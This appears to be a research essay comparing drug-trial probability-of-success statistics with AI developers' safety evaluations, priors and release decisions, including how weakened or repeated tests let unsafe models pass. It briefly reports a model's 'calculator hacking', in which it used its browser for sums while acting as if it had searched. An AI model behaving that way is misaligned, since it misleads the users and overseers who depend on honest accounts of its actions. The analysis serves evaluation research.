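Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5 to be very low, partly because the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already assessed as very low. This reasoning resembles a trial designed to show that a new drug is about as good as an existing one. It saves work, but if the assessment of Fable 5 was wrong, the assessment of Opus 5 may be wrong for the same reason.

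The other concerns a test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish between capable models. Those are sensible reasons to distrust the test, but the formula for the probability of success has no category for inconclusive results. If a developer would release a model after such a result, the result counts as a pass in the calculation.

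Researchers also disagree about what should count as success in clinical trials, and the choice of criterion can reverse a trial's verdict. In *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026) reanalysed a trial of 706 patients who had gone into shock after a heart attack. Doctors had used a catheter to open either only the artery that caused the heart attack or all the badly narrowed arteries. Within a year, 50.0% of the first group and 56.9% of the second had died or needed treatment for kidney failure. With a nearly uninformative prior, the probability that the simpler procedure was better was 96.5%. The trial failed because the customary 2.5% limit on the type I error rate requires a probability of 97.5%.

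Yang and colleagues then applied the 2.5% limit to a different error, the probability that the treatment doesn't work given that the trial has succeeded. They estimated this error using a design prior based on older patient records, which favoured the simpler procedure. The requirement fell to 77.2%, and the same data passed easily. But with this lower requirement, a treatment with no advantage would pass roughly 23% of the time. They consider either limit legitimate if the sponsor and the regulator agree on it beforehand.

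AI developers have no regulator with whom to agree on safety criteria, and few public standards to use instead. The Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, objects that the industry has no clear public standard for what makes a model "safe" or "dangerous". The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the next month.

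Even a well-chosen criterion covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the kinds of safety claims that developers publish, and separates claims that evaluations were sufficient to support a release from claims about the remaining risk. Passing an evaluation bears most directly on the first kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety.

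### How much a pass is worth

The remaining premise is that passing the evaluation is a reliable sign of safety, and an example shows how much depends on it. Suppose a model is unsafe if it would contribute to serious harm more often than some agreed limit, and safe otherwise. Safe models pass the developer's evaluation 95% of the time, and unsafe models pass 30% of the time. The developer gives its new model a 95% chance of being safe.

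If the developer's prior is right, 9,500 of every 10,000 models like this one are safe, and 9,025 of those pass. The other 500 are unsafe, and 150 of those pass. Altogether 9,175 models pass, so the marginal probability of success is 91.8%. Of the models that pass, 9,025 are safe, so the posterior probability of safety is 98.4%.

A critic who gives the model only a 50% chance of being safe would calculate a marginal probability of success of 62.5% and a posterior of 76%. The FDA likens the posterior to the positive predictive value of a diagnostic test, which is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. That share depends on both how common the disease is and how accurate the test is. Similarly, the developer and the critic can fully agree on how accurate the evaluation is and still disagree about how likely a model that passed it is to be safe.

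A pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, whatever they were before. It raises the developer's odds from 19:1 to about 60:1, and the critic's from 1:1 to about 3.2:1.

### What happens when the test gets weaker

Now suppose the developer switches to an easier evaluation, which 99% of safe models and 90% of unsafe models pass. A pass now multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.1, so it is very weak evidence.

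| | 95% prior, original test | 95% prior, weaker test | 50% prior, original test | 50% prior, weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability of success | 91.8% | 98.6% | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| Joint probability of success | 90.3% | 94.1% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Probability that a model that passes is safe | 98.4% | 95.4% | 76.0% | 52.4% |
| Chance of a correct decision (u-PoS) | 93.8% | 94.6% | 82.5% | 54.5% |

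The marginal probability of success rises under both priors, although the model is the same and the developer has learned less about it. Under the critic's prior, it rises by 32 percentage points, mostly because unsafe models now pass. The probability that a passing model is safe falls under both priors. Under the developer's prior, that probability is now only slightly above the initial 95%.

The joint version, which Kunzmann and colleagues prefer, does not solve the problem. It excludes unsafe models that pass, so it rises less, but it still rises because a few more safe models pass and nothing is subtracted for the unsafe ones. The conditional version is the pass rate of safe models, which rises from 95% to 99%.

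De Santis and colleagues designed u-PoS to count false successes as mistakes, but it can still rise when the test is weakened. Switching to the weaker test lowers the critic's u-PoS from 82.5% to 54.5% but raises the developer's from 93.8% to 94.6%. Under the developer's prior, out of 10,000 models, the weaker test passes 380 safe ones that the original test would have failed, along with 300 more unsafe ones. This is an improvement if both kinds of mistake count equally. The weaker test gets a higher u-PoS whenever the prior probability of safety is above 93.75%.

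By this score, the developer would do even better with no evaluation, because releasing every model would be correct 95% of the time. This result depends on treating a needless delay and the release of an unsafe model as equally bad. If the unsafe release counts as little as 1.3 times as bad, the original test again scores higher than the weaker one.

De Santis and colleagues also prove that, unless the prior is completely certain one way or the other, u-PoS is higher than the marginal probability of success exactly when the test fails more than half of the cases it should fail. The developer's u-PoS is two points above its marginal figure with the original test and four points below it with the weaker test. An outsider given both figures could therefore tell that the weaker test passes most unsafe models, without knowing the developer's prior.

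### When the developer designs the test

Suppose a company or a law allowed releases whenever the marginal probability of success was at least 95%. With the original test, the developer in the example would fall short, because its probability is 91.8%. It could improve the model, which is slow and expensive, or lower the pass mark. The easier evaluation would raise the probability to 98.6%, but it would also triple the number of unsafe models that pass.

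The developer could make this change in good faith. Under its own prior, 825 of the 10,000 models fail the original test and 475 of those are safe, so it would believe that most failures are false alarms, and the evaluation would seem to need fixing. The same change looks reckless to the critic, under whose prior only 250 of 3,750 failures are false alarms.

Repeating a test can weaken it in much the same way. If a developer may run the original evaluation up to three times, with independent results, and needs only one pass, an unsafe model's chance of passing rises from 30% to about 66%. The developer's probability of success rises to 98.3%, but its posterior after a pass falls to 96.7%. A test may also be weaker than its designers believe because some unsafe models are dangerous in ways it doesn't measure.

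Yang and colleagues think a sponsor should judge the success criterion mainly by the conditional figure and use the marginal figure as a secondary check on whether a trial is feasible. This is reasonable advice in drug development, because the regulator separately limits how often useless drugs may pass. Without such a limit, an easy test would score well on the conditional figure too.

If a similar limit in the AI example held the pass rate for unsafe models to 2.5%, while safe models still passed 95% of the time, even the critic would be 97.4% sure that a model that had passed was safe. The marginal probability of success would fall from 91.8% to 90.4% for the developer and from 62.5% to 48.8% for the critic. With the unsafe pass rate fixed, the developer could no longer raise this probability by letting more unsafe models through, and the probability would again be a useful forecast for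 planning.

Someone other than the developer would probably have to set the limit and check it. The Federation of American Scientists has a related concern about the government's classified cyber capability tests, which determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation wants independent research centres to assess the process. The case for separating the two roles seems at least as strong for a company whose revenue depends on the result.

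The limit would also be hard to verify. The 2.1% false-positive rate in the 20-patient trial came from arithmetic alone, because a useless drug leaves each patient with the same even chance of recovery as before. A developer has no equivalent assumption about how an unsafe model would score on an evaluation. To estimate how often unsafe models pass, it needs unsafe models to test, either ones it deliberately trained to behave badly or past models that caused harm after passing. It then has to argue that the next unsafe model would behave like those.

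## Where a sponsor's prior comes from and how accurate such priors have been

The developer and the critic in the last example agreed on how good the evaluation was and differed only in their priors, 95% and 50%, neither of which was based on evidence. A drug sponsor can usually base its prior on earlier trials of the same drug, the record of similar drugs, and structured questioning of experts. AI developers have something similar to each of these, but the similarity is weakest for the risks that could do the most harm.

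### Earlier trials of the same drug

The simplest prior for a Phase III trial is the Phase II estimate with its margin of error. This works if both trials use the same dose, the same kind of patient and the same outcome, but often they don't. A Phase II trial may measure a blood marker over 12 weeks, while the Phase III trial counts deaths over years. *Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021) cites an FDA report on 22 cases in which the two phases disagreed. In some of them, the drug did well on a short-term measure in Phase II but had no lasting benefit.

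An AI developer's closest equivalent is its experience with the model before general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for instance, mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners alongside the company's own tests. How far such results carry over to real use is a large question, but even results that carry over perfectly can mislead because of how people choose which ones to act on.

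Phase III priors are subject to selection bias because sponsors start Phase III only when Phase II looks promising, which favors estimates that chance has inflated. In a set-up that Hampson and colleagues use, a Phase II trial has 80% power at the effect the sponsor hopes for, but the drug's true effect is half that size. The trial reaches significance about 29% of the time. When it does, the estimate averages 1.85 times the true effect, or 92% of what the sponsor hoped for.

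A small review of drugs at Pfizer led some statisticians to propose cutting every Phase II estimate by 10%. In the same set-up, this cut is about right for a drug as good as the sponsor hopes, because significant trials overstate its effect by roughly an eighth. For a drug half as good, the reduced estimate is still 66% too high. Hampson and colleagues object more generally that no fixed discount can be correct, because the bias depends on the size of the trial and on how well the drug works. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* treats the discount as something to choose when planning the Phase II and Phase III trials together.

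AI developers face the same bias when they choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Suppose ten checkpoints all give harmful answers to 2% of risky requests, and the developer tests each one on 1,000 requests. By chance alone, the best of the ten will typically give only 13 or 14 harmful answers instead of 20. A developer who picks that checkpoint for its score and then cites the score as evidence of safety will understate its rate of harmful answers by about a third. Real checkpoints differ, so the one with the best score is probably safer than most of the others, but by less than the difference in their scores.

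The developer can remedy this fairly easily by testing the chosen checkpoint again, on requests that played no part in the choice, and basing its prior on the second score. It should not then present the two scores as separate evidence. *Combined assessment of early and late‐phase outcomes in orphan drug development* describes this mistake in trials for rare diseases, where people may see a promising Phase II result and a good Phase III result as reinforcing each other, although the Phase III trial took place only because the Phase II result looked good.

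### Base rates and what counts as a similar case

The record of other drugs helps to correct for luck. According to *Predicting drug approvals*, companies usually take the historical approval rate for drugs of the same type and phase, then adjust it in an unstructured discussion of the project's particular risks. The historical rates are well supported. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* uses 406,038 entries of trial data on more than 21,000 compounds. Hampson and colleagues think the discussion is the weak part, because teams will adjust the rate differently and their reasons will be hard to trace.

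A base rate comes from a reference class, the set of past cases someone has chosen to count, and that choice can change the rate a great deal. Novartis has a statistical model that estimates success rates from features such as the disease, the type of molecule and whether regulators have already approved the drug for something else. According to *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021), the model estimated a 24% chance of getting through Phase II for a new asthma pill and about 46% for a pill in the company's cardiovascular, metabolic and kidney category that was already approved for other conditions.

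To apply the rate from a reference class to a new case, one has to treat the new case as exchangeable with the old ones. Cases are exchangeable if there is no known difference between them that would make one order of their outcomes likelier than another. With three drugs, and 1 standing for a failure, this means

Pr(1, 0, 0) = Pr(0, 1, 0) = Pr(0, 0, 1)

and likewise for the orders with two failures. The drugs needn't be alike. It is enough that the sponsor has no idea which of them will fail. Once it learns something relevant, for instance that one of them is a cancer drug, it has to adjust the rate or narrow the class, and a narrower class contains fewer cases.

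Suppose we learn that exactly one of four successive models from one AI developer helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Many people would bet on the newest because it is the most capable. Others might bet on the oldest because its safeguards were the weakest. Anyone with a reason to favor one model doesn't regard the four as exchangeable.

For milder misbehaviour, there are data to check this against. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used an automated grader to estimate how often four successive OpenAI models produced disallowed content in real ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

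| Type of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues compared all nine types in this way, which gave 27 changes from one model to the next. Twenty-three of these were by a factor of about 2.5 or less, so the previous model's rate is a usable but rough first guess, at least for a close successor with similar users. Thirteen of the changes were by a factor of at least 1.5, and some rates, like the one for hate, went up, down and up again. Much of this variation may have little to do with the models, since the typical rate varied more within one model's time in service than between neighbouring models,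 and OpenAI changed its instructions to the models over the same period.

A reference class also cannot supply a rate for something that has never happened before. For example, nobody could have estimated from GPT-5 how often GPT-5.1 would do what Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking." In this new behavior, the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search.

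Earlier models become a weaker basis for a prior as capabilities, safeguards and uses change. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. Stronger safeguards probably make the release safer, but they also make the rates from earlier models a poorer guide. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its next major model and the first with a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from red-teamers. This is a good reason to lower the earlier rate for the kinds of requests both models received, but not for attacks that Astra can carry out and Sol could not. OpenAI has no earlier model from which to estimate a rate for those attacks.

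Drug companies sometimes have this problem too. Hampson and colleagues concede that industry success rates may be irrelevant to highly innovative medicines such as new gene therapies, and suggest asking experts about the drug's effect directly. Such medicines are exceptions, but a company that regularly releases the most capable AI model yet made faces the same problem with every major release.

### Asking experts

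Informally surveying colleagues gives an unreliable prior, since people tend to be overconfident and to follow whoever speaks first. Many drug companies therefore use a fixed procedure. Holzhauer and colleagues describe one such procedure, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), and apply it to fevipiprant, an asthma pill that Novartis was developing.

Before the meeting, the organisers send the experts a dossier of the evidence. At the meeting, each expert privately writes down the highest and lowest values that seem plausible. The limits come first because thinking about extremes makes people less overconfident. Each expert then gives a median, and two values that divide the plausible range into three equally likely parts. A facilitator reveals everyone's answers, and the experts argue about the differences. They then settle on what a rational impartial observer would believe after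 listening to them, even if they still disagree among themselves, and a statistician fits a probability distribution to that.

The Phase II trials of fevipiprant had not measured its effect on moderate-to-severe asthma attacks, the main outcome in Phase III, but one had measured eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' sputum. The facilitator therefore asked five experts how much the drug would reduce attacks if it reduced eosinophils by 65%. They agreed that an impartial observer would see a 30% chance that attacks would fall by less than 25%, a 50% chance that they would fall by less than 35%, and a 30% chance that they would fall by more than 40%. The experts then gave median estimates of the reduction in attacks for other eosinophil reductions, so that the statisticians could turn the Phase II result into a prior for Phase III.

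GSK, another large drug company, also uses SHELF. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that the company routinely questions experts in this way and calculates a probability of success at key points in a project. According to Stylianou, Blanks and colleagues in *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* (2022), GSK started doing this because it had been treating the nominal 90% power of its Phase III trials as their chance of success, while the industry's actual success rate was clearly lower.

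Stylianou and colleagues used GSK's method for a proposed trial in Kenya, which would test whether rubbing sunflower seed oil on the skin of very small newborns saves lives. They asked a panel how likely the oil was to have any measurable benefit and, if it had one, what range of effects was plausible. For babies weighing up to 1,500 grams, the panel gave a 66% chance of some benefit and a range of 1% to 50% fewer deaths. The prior therefore put 34% of its weight on zero effect and spread the other 66% evenly over that range. The team simulated a million trials, counting a trial as positive if it showed a statistically significant reduction of at least 15%, and found a 47% probability of success.

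A hand calculation gives almost the same answer. About 71% of the panel's range lies above a 15% reduction, and 71% of 66% is 47%. The result depended almost entirely on the panel's two answers, but the simulation was still worth doing because it could have shown that the trial was too small.

A two-part prior would suit some questions about AI. A developer could ask its experts how likely a model is to have a dangerous tendency, and then how often that tendency would appear if the model has it. Anthropic's verbal ratings, such as "very unlikely", are a rough version of the first part. A SHELF exercise would add numerical estimates, first answers given in private, and a record of who disagreed and why.

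Formal elicitation cannot add evidence. The dossier for the asthma workshop included 22 trials of other treatments, which showed how eosinophil counts and asthma attacks had changed together. Experts judging whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe have no comparable set of outcomes. Questioning them more carefully has some value because it will reveal what they believe and how sure they are, but they may all share the same error.

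### How Novartis puts the sources together

The method Hampson and colleagues developed at Novartis combines all three sources. They illustrate it with the drug from the cardiovascular, metabolic and kidney category, for which the company planned one Phase III trial. To count as a success, the drug had to win approval and also meet the company's targets for how well it should work, because insurers might not pay for a drug that missed them.

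1. **Find the industry rates.** A model fitted to records of 7,956 development programmes gives the success rate for drugs with similar characteristics. In this case it was 70% for Phase III and 88% for approval afterwards.
2. **Build a sceptical prior.** The prior is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on no effect and one on the target effect. The statisticians set the weights so that a standard development programme would succeed as often as the industry rates imply. Here the "no effect" curve got 23% of the weight.
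3. **Add the Phase II data.** Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the drug's own results. If the Phase II estimate was better than the target, this moves it back towards zero, which partly corrects for selection bias. The correction is smaller when the trial was large.
4. **Connect the two phases.** The Phase II trial had measured a biomarker, whereas Phase III would count clinical events and deaths. Four experts judged how one related to the other. Each had 25 chips, worth 4% of probability apiece, to distribute over the possible effects.
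5. **Simulate Phase III.** The drug reached statistical significance on the main outcome in 57% of the simulated trials. In 50% it also met the target and showed a favourable trend in deaths.
6. **Allow for a safety failure.** The statisticians multiplied by 0.96, the chance that no safety problem would end the programme, which left 48%.
7. **Allow for everything else.** The team rated five remaining risks, such as poor manufacturing or a trial design that regulators might dislike, as low, medium or high. Thirty senior colleagues had previously estimated how often programmes with various ratings would fail. This gave a factor of 0.80 and a final probability of success of 38%.

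The sixth step matters most for AI. Everything up to that point uses evidence about this particular drug, but the safety factor comes from the industry's record of failures:

Pr(no safety failure) = 1 − Pr(failure in Phase III) × Pr(safety was the reason | failure)

For this drug, that is 1 − 0.30 × 0.15, or about 0.96. The 0.15 is the share of Phase III failures that companies attributed to safety, among non-oncology programmes that entered the phase between 2012 and 2018. Hampson and colleagues use this substitute because Phase II trials are rarely large or long enough to reveal the side effects that would stop a drug later, especially rare ones.

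The statisticians acknowledge that their calculation is coarse. Companies usually record only one reason for a failure, and the "strategic reasons" they often give may really mean poor safety or efficacy. The calculation also assumes that safety and efficacy failures are independent. The data for cancer drugs contained no Phase III failures due to safety, so the statisticians entered 1% to avoid ruling them out. A team that knows of a particular safety concern can raise the drug's risk rating in the last step. Otherwise, two drugs with the same industry rates get the same safety factor, even if one had more worrying side effects in Phase II.

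An AI developer that copied the method would have trouble setting the prior. It has plenty of data on how well its model works but, like the drug company, very little on rare and serious harm. The drug company can use records of hundreds of failed programmes with a stated cause. No such list exists for AI releases, and compiling one would be hard because a release, unlike a trial, doesn't end with a verdict of success or failure.

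### How accurate drug forecasts have been

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the scientists in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials to predict the outcomes. Only 740 replied, and by June 2019 the main result was available for 104 of their trials. On average, the investigators had given the new treatment a 59.6% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. It did so in 45 of the 104 trials (43.3%).

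To measure accuracy, Benjamin and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecast probability for trial i, and oᵢ is 1 if the trial succeeded and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. The investigators also scored 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.30. They were much worse at predicting whether trials would finish on time. On average they gave this a 72.2% chance, but only 13.4% of trials did, and their Brier score was 0.52.

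The investigators could still partly tell which trials would succeed. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time. The main problem was that their forecasts were too high and too extreme. Benjamin and colleagues attribute about 0.06 of the score to this error, so the investigators would have scored roughly 0.19 if they had distinguished between trials equally well but scaled their probabilities properly. A company can make this correction if it has a record of its own past forecasts, but otherwise it has to guess how optimistic it is.

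Benjamin and colleagues also asked respondents for the probability that severe side effects would exceed a certain level. They did not publish the results because trials report side effects too inconsistently. The survey's only safety forecast was therefore never scored.

These answers came from a five-minute email survey, mostly of academics, and only 15 of the 104 trials had a purely commercial sponsor. In *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025) examined 50 trials that a Dutch ethics committee had approved between 2015 and 2018. They compared the effect that investigators assumed when deciding how many patients to recruit with the effect the trial found. The assumed effect was larger in 40 of the trials. On a standardised scale, the median assumed effect was 0.60 and the median observed effect was 0.43. The committee asked for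 a justification of the effect size only three times.

An assumed effect isn't necessarily the effect investigators expect, though. Benjamin and colleagues point out that investigators who can't recruit enough patients may assume a large effect they don't believe in to justify a small trial.

In the 15 industry-sponsored trials that Jansen and colleagues examined, the typical excess was small or zero. Ten of these trials had a significant result, compared with 15 of the 35 that academic investigators had started. Companies may know more by this stage, or be more careful when their own money is at stake, but we can't tell which from 15 trials from one committee. The excess was large where investigators had based the assumed effect on opinion alone, but only two trials had done so, which is too few to count heavily against expert priors.

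The fevipiprant workshop is the best evidence for asking experts properly. Novartis held it in July 2019, when the Phase III trials were nearly complete but nobody had seen the results. The experts' judgements gave a 4% probability of success, mainly because they thought the drug would not improve lung function enough to meet its target and the target for reducing attacks was high. The results supported both judgements, all but ruling out an effect as large as either target, and Novartis did not apply for approval in asthma.

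Holzhauer and colleagues warn against making too much of a single example. Someone who gave every drug a 4% chance would have looked just as accurate here. The exercise also took place four years after the company decided to start Phase III, and the experts had some evidence that did not exist then. Still, the example suggests that a structured process can produce an unwelcome estimate, lower than the company's original one, even when two of the five experts are on the drug's own team.

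### Forecasts by an AI developer

OpenAI has published numerical forecasts of its own models' misbehaviour and checked them after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader measured the share of new replies that were unacceptable. They used this rate to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and later ran the same grader on real conversations with it.

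The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. For the nine types of disallowed content, they were right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that earlier models handled badly, was right in seven of the 13. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated.

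Individual forecasts could still be far off. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They think this happened mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real product's working conditions closely enough, which may be fixable. Of the nine forecasts for disallowed content in GPT-5.4, six were too low, two were too high and one was almost exactly right. For harassment, they predicted 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies and found 63.4. A developer relying on these forecasts would have expected a somewhat better-behaved model than it got, though this doesn't prove optimism, since nobody chose the numbers by judgement.

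The simulation was also no more accurate overall than simply forecasting that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that it would be more accurate. The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate did not. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change substantially.

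Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, before looking at any of the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. Only the March forecasts could have informed the release, and they did not clearly beat either the old rates or the usual test. The April forecasts did beat the usual test, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. This is decent evidence for the improved method, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew on the day of the release.

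OpenAI has continued to publish such estimates. In the GPT-5.5 system card, from April, it estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies might violate the harassment policy, and acknowledged that such estimates sometimes have significant biases. The figure does not account for the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected a lower rate in the product. In June, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described the method as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

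All of these forecasts concern events that happen often enough to count. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each test query, the probability that it will produce a harmful response. The highest probability found so far rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the method can extrapolate to as many as a thousand times more queries than were tested. The paper reports that this predicted when various kinds of bad behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The extrapolation assumes exchangeability between queries, as the earlier forecasts did between models, and a determined attacker has good reason to send queries unlike the tested ones.

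## How much of the answer the prior supplies when harm is rare

When a developer has tested for a catastrophic failure and never seen one, the conclusions it can draw about the risk depend on what it believed before testing.

Suppose a model carries out long computer tasks on its own, and serious failures, such as wiping a customer's data, are tolerable if they happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. The developer runs 10,000 realistic test tasks and sees no serious failures. How sure can the developer be that the true rate is below the limit?

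### Ten thousand clean tasks

Statisticians often describe beliefs about a failure rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), because it makes Bayes' theorem a matter of addition. Each failure adds 1 to a, and each clean task adds 1 to b. Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under Beta(1, b), the probability that the rate is below a limit t is

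Pr(rate < t) = 1 − (1 − t)^b

A developer that starts with the flat prior and sees 10,000 clean tasks ends at Beta(1, 10,001). The probability that the rate is tolerable is then

1 − 0.99999^10,001 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. To be 95% sure, the developer needs 0.99999^b to fall to 0.05, which takes a b of about 299,571. The test supplies 10,000 of that, so the developer has to start from Beta(1, 289,571). In other words, it has to be as confident before the test as someone who began with the flat prior and then watched about 290,000 clean tasks.

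That figure is the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. The FDA counts it in patients and suggests comparing it with the size of the planned trial. In the earlier example of a trial with 90% power, the sponsor's prior carried a quarter as much information as the trial, while here the prior carries 29 times as much as the test.

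Before any testing, this prior gives a 94.5% probability (1 − 0.99999^289,571) that the rate is tolerable, and the test adds half a percentage point.

The test adds so little because intolerable models usually pass it. A model exactly at the limit has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, and a model with ten times that failure rate still has a 37% chance. Averaged over the developer's prior, about 97% of tolerable models and 87% of intolerable ones pass. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the model is tolerable by only 1.1, as in the earlier example with the weakened evaluation.

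The developer can also forecast the test. If success means no serious failures in n tasks, averaging over Beta(1, b) gives a simple formula:

Pr(clean test) = b / (b + n)

The marginal probability of success is 289,571 / 299,571, or 96.7%, under the developer's prior and 1 / 10,001, or 0.01%, under the flat prior. Two people watching the same test of the same model could publish figures that differ by a factor of nearly 10,000.

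The fraction b / (b + n) is also the prior's share of the total evidence, so with priors of this form, a developer that relies more on its prior gets a higher probability of success.

### What it would take without the prior

Engineers and medical statisticians use the rule of three when a test produces no failures. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is because a system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. To put the limit at 1 in 100,000, the developer therefore needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure.

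The flat prior leads to almost exactly the same number, 299,571. The developer in the example has run 10,000 of these tasks and relies on its prior for the other 290,000 or so. It may have good reasons for that prior, drawn from earlier models or its knowledge of the safeguards. Expressing the prior as a number of unobserved tasks gives a critic something definite to dispute, unlike "we are confident that this is rare."

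Suppose the developer runs all 300,000 tasks, so that nobody has to accept its prior. It forecasts the result using its own prior as the design prior and the flat prior as the analysis prior. Lee (2023), in *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting*, calls these the "sampling prior" and the "fitting prior". The probability of success is 289,571 / (289,571 + 299,571), or 49%. The developer is 94.5% sure that its model is tolerable, yet it gives itself only about an even chance of proving this to someone who doesn't share its prior. This is because a tolerable model can easily fail during so long a test. A model that fails on average once in 300,000 tasks is well within the limit, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once and so spoiling the test.

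These calculations also assume that the tasks are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the 10,000 tasks are really 500 scenarios, each reworded 20 times, and rewording never changes the outcome, the test provides only as much information as 500 independent tasks. Under the flat prior, the probability that the rate is tolerable then drops from 9.5% to 0.5%. Under the developer's prior, it drops only from 95.0% to 94.5%, so the developer's posterior barely reflects the 95% fall in effective sample size.

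### Why a flat prior is not neutral

The flat prior makes strong assumptions that nobody who has used a modern AI model believes, so a critic can't justify substituting it for the developer's prior by saying that it assumes nothing. It gives a 50% chance that the model fails seriously in more than half of its tasks, and only a 0.001% chance that the rate of serious failure is tolerable.

The choice of prior rarely matters in an ordinary drug trial, because data from a few hundred patients usually outweigh a flat prior. The FDA cautions that when the data provide little information about a quantity, a noninformative prior can put weight on values that everyone knows are unlikely and greatly affect the estimate. The agency also notes that a lack of information can be expressed in several ways, none of which is universally preferred.

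When harm is rare, the choice among noninformative priors greatly affects the answer. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is one standard choice. One could also give equal weight to each tenfold range of rates, so that a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. That prior needs a lowest rate, which the data cannot determine.

| Prior | Chance that the rate is tolerable, before the test | After 10,000 clean tasks | Forecast chance of a clean test |
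|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.001% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.2% | 35% | 0.6% |
| Equal weight per power of ten, down to 1 in a million | 17% | 55% | 29% |
| Equal weight per power of ten, down to 1 in a billion | 44% | 83% | 53% |
| Developer's, Beta(1, 289,571) | 94.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% |

The first four priors all have some claim to express ignorance, and they give answers from 9.5% to 83%.

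Mixing a flat prior with the developer's is no safer. The FDA describes mixtures of an informative and a noninformative prior as a way to borrow less from old data when the new data disagree with them. A critic who gives the developer's prior a weight of 1% and the flat prior 99% starts out less than 1% sure that the rate is tolerable, but is 94% sure after 10,000 clean tasks. The flat prior gave a clean test a chance of only 1 in 10,001, so the result shifts nearly all the weight to the developer's prior. A cautious critic needs an alternative to the developer's prior under which a clean test is plausible.

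### Discounted and sceptical priors

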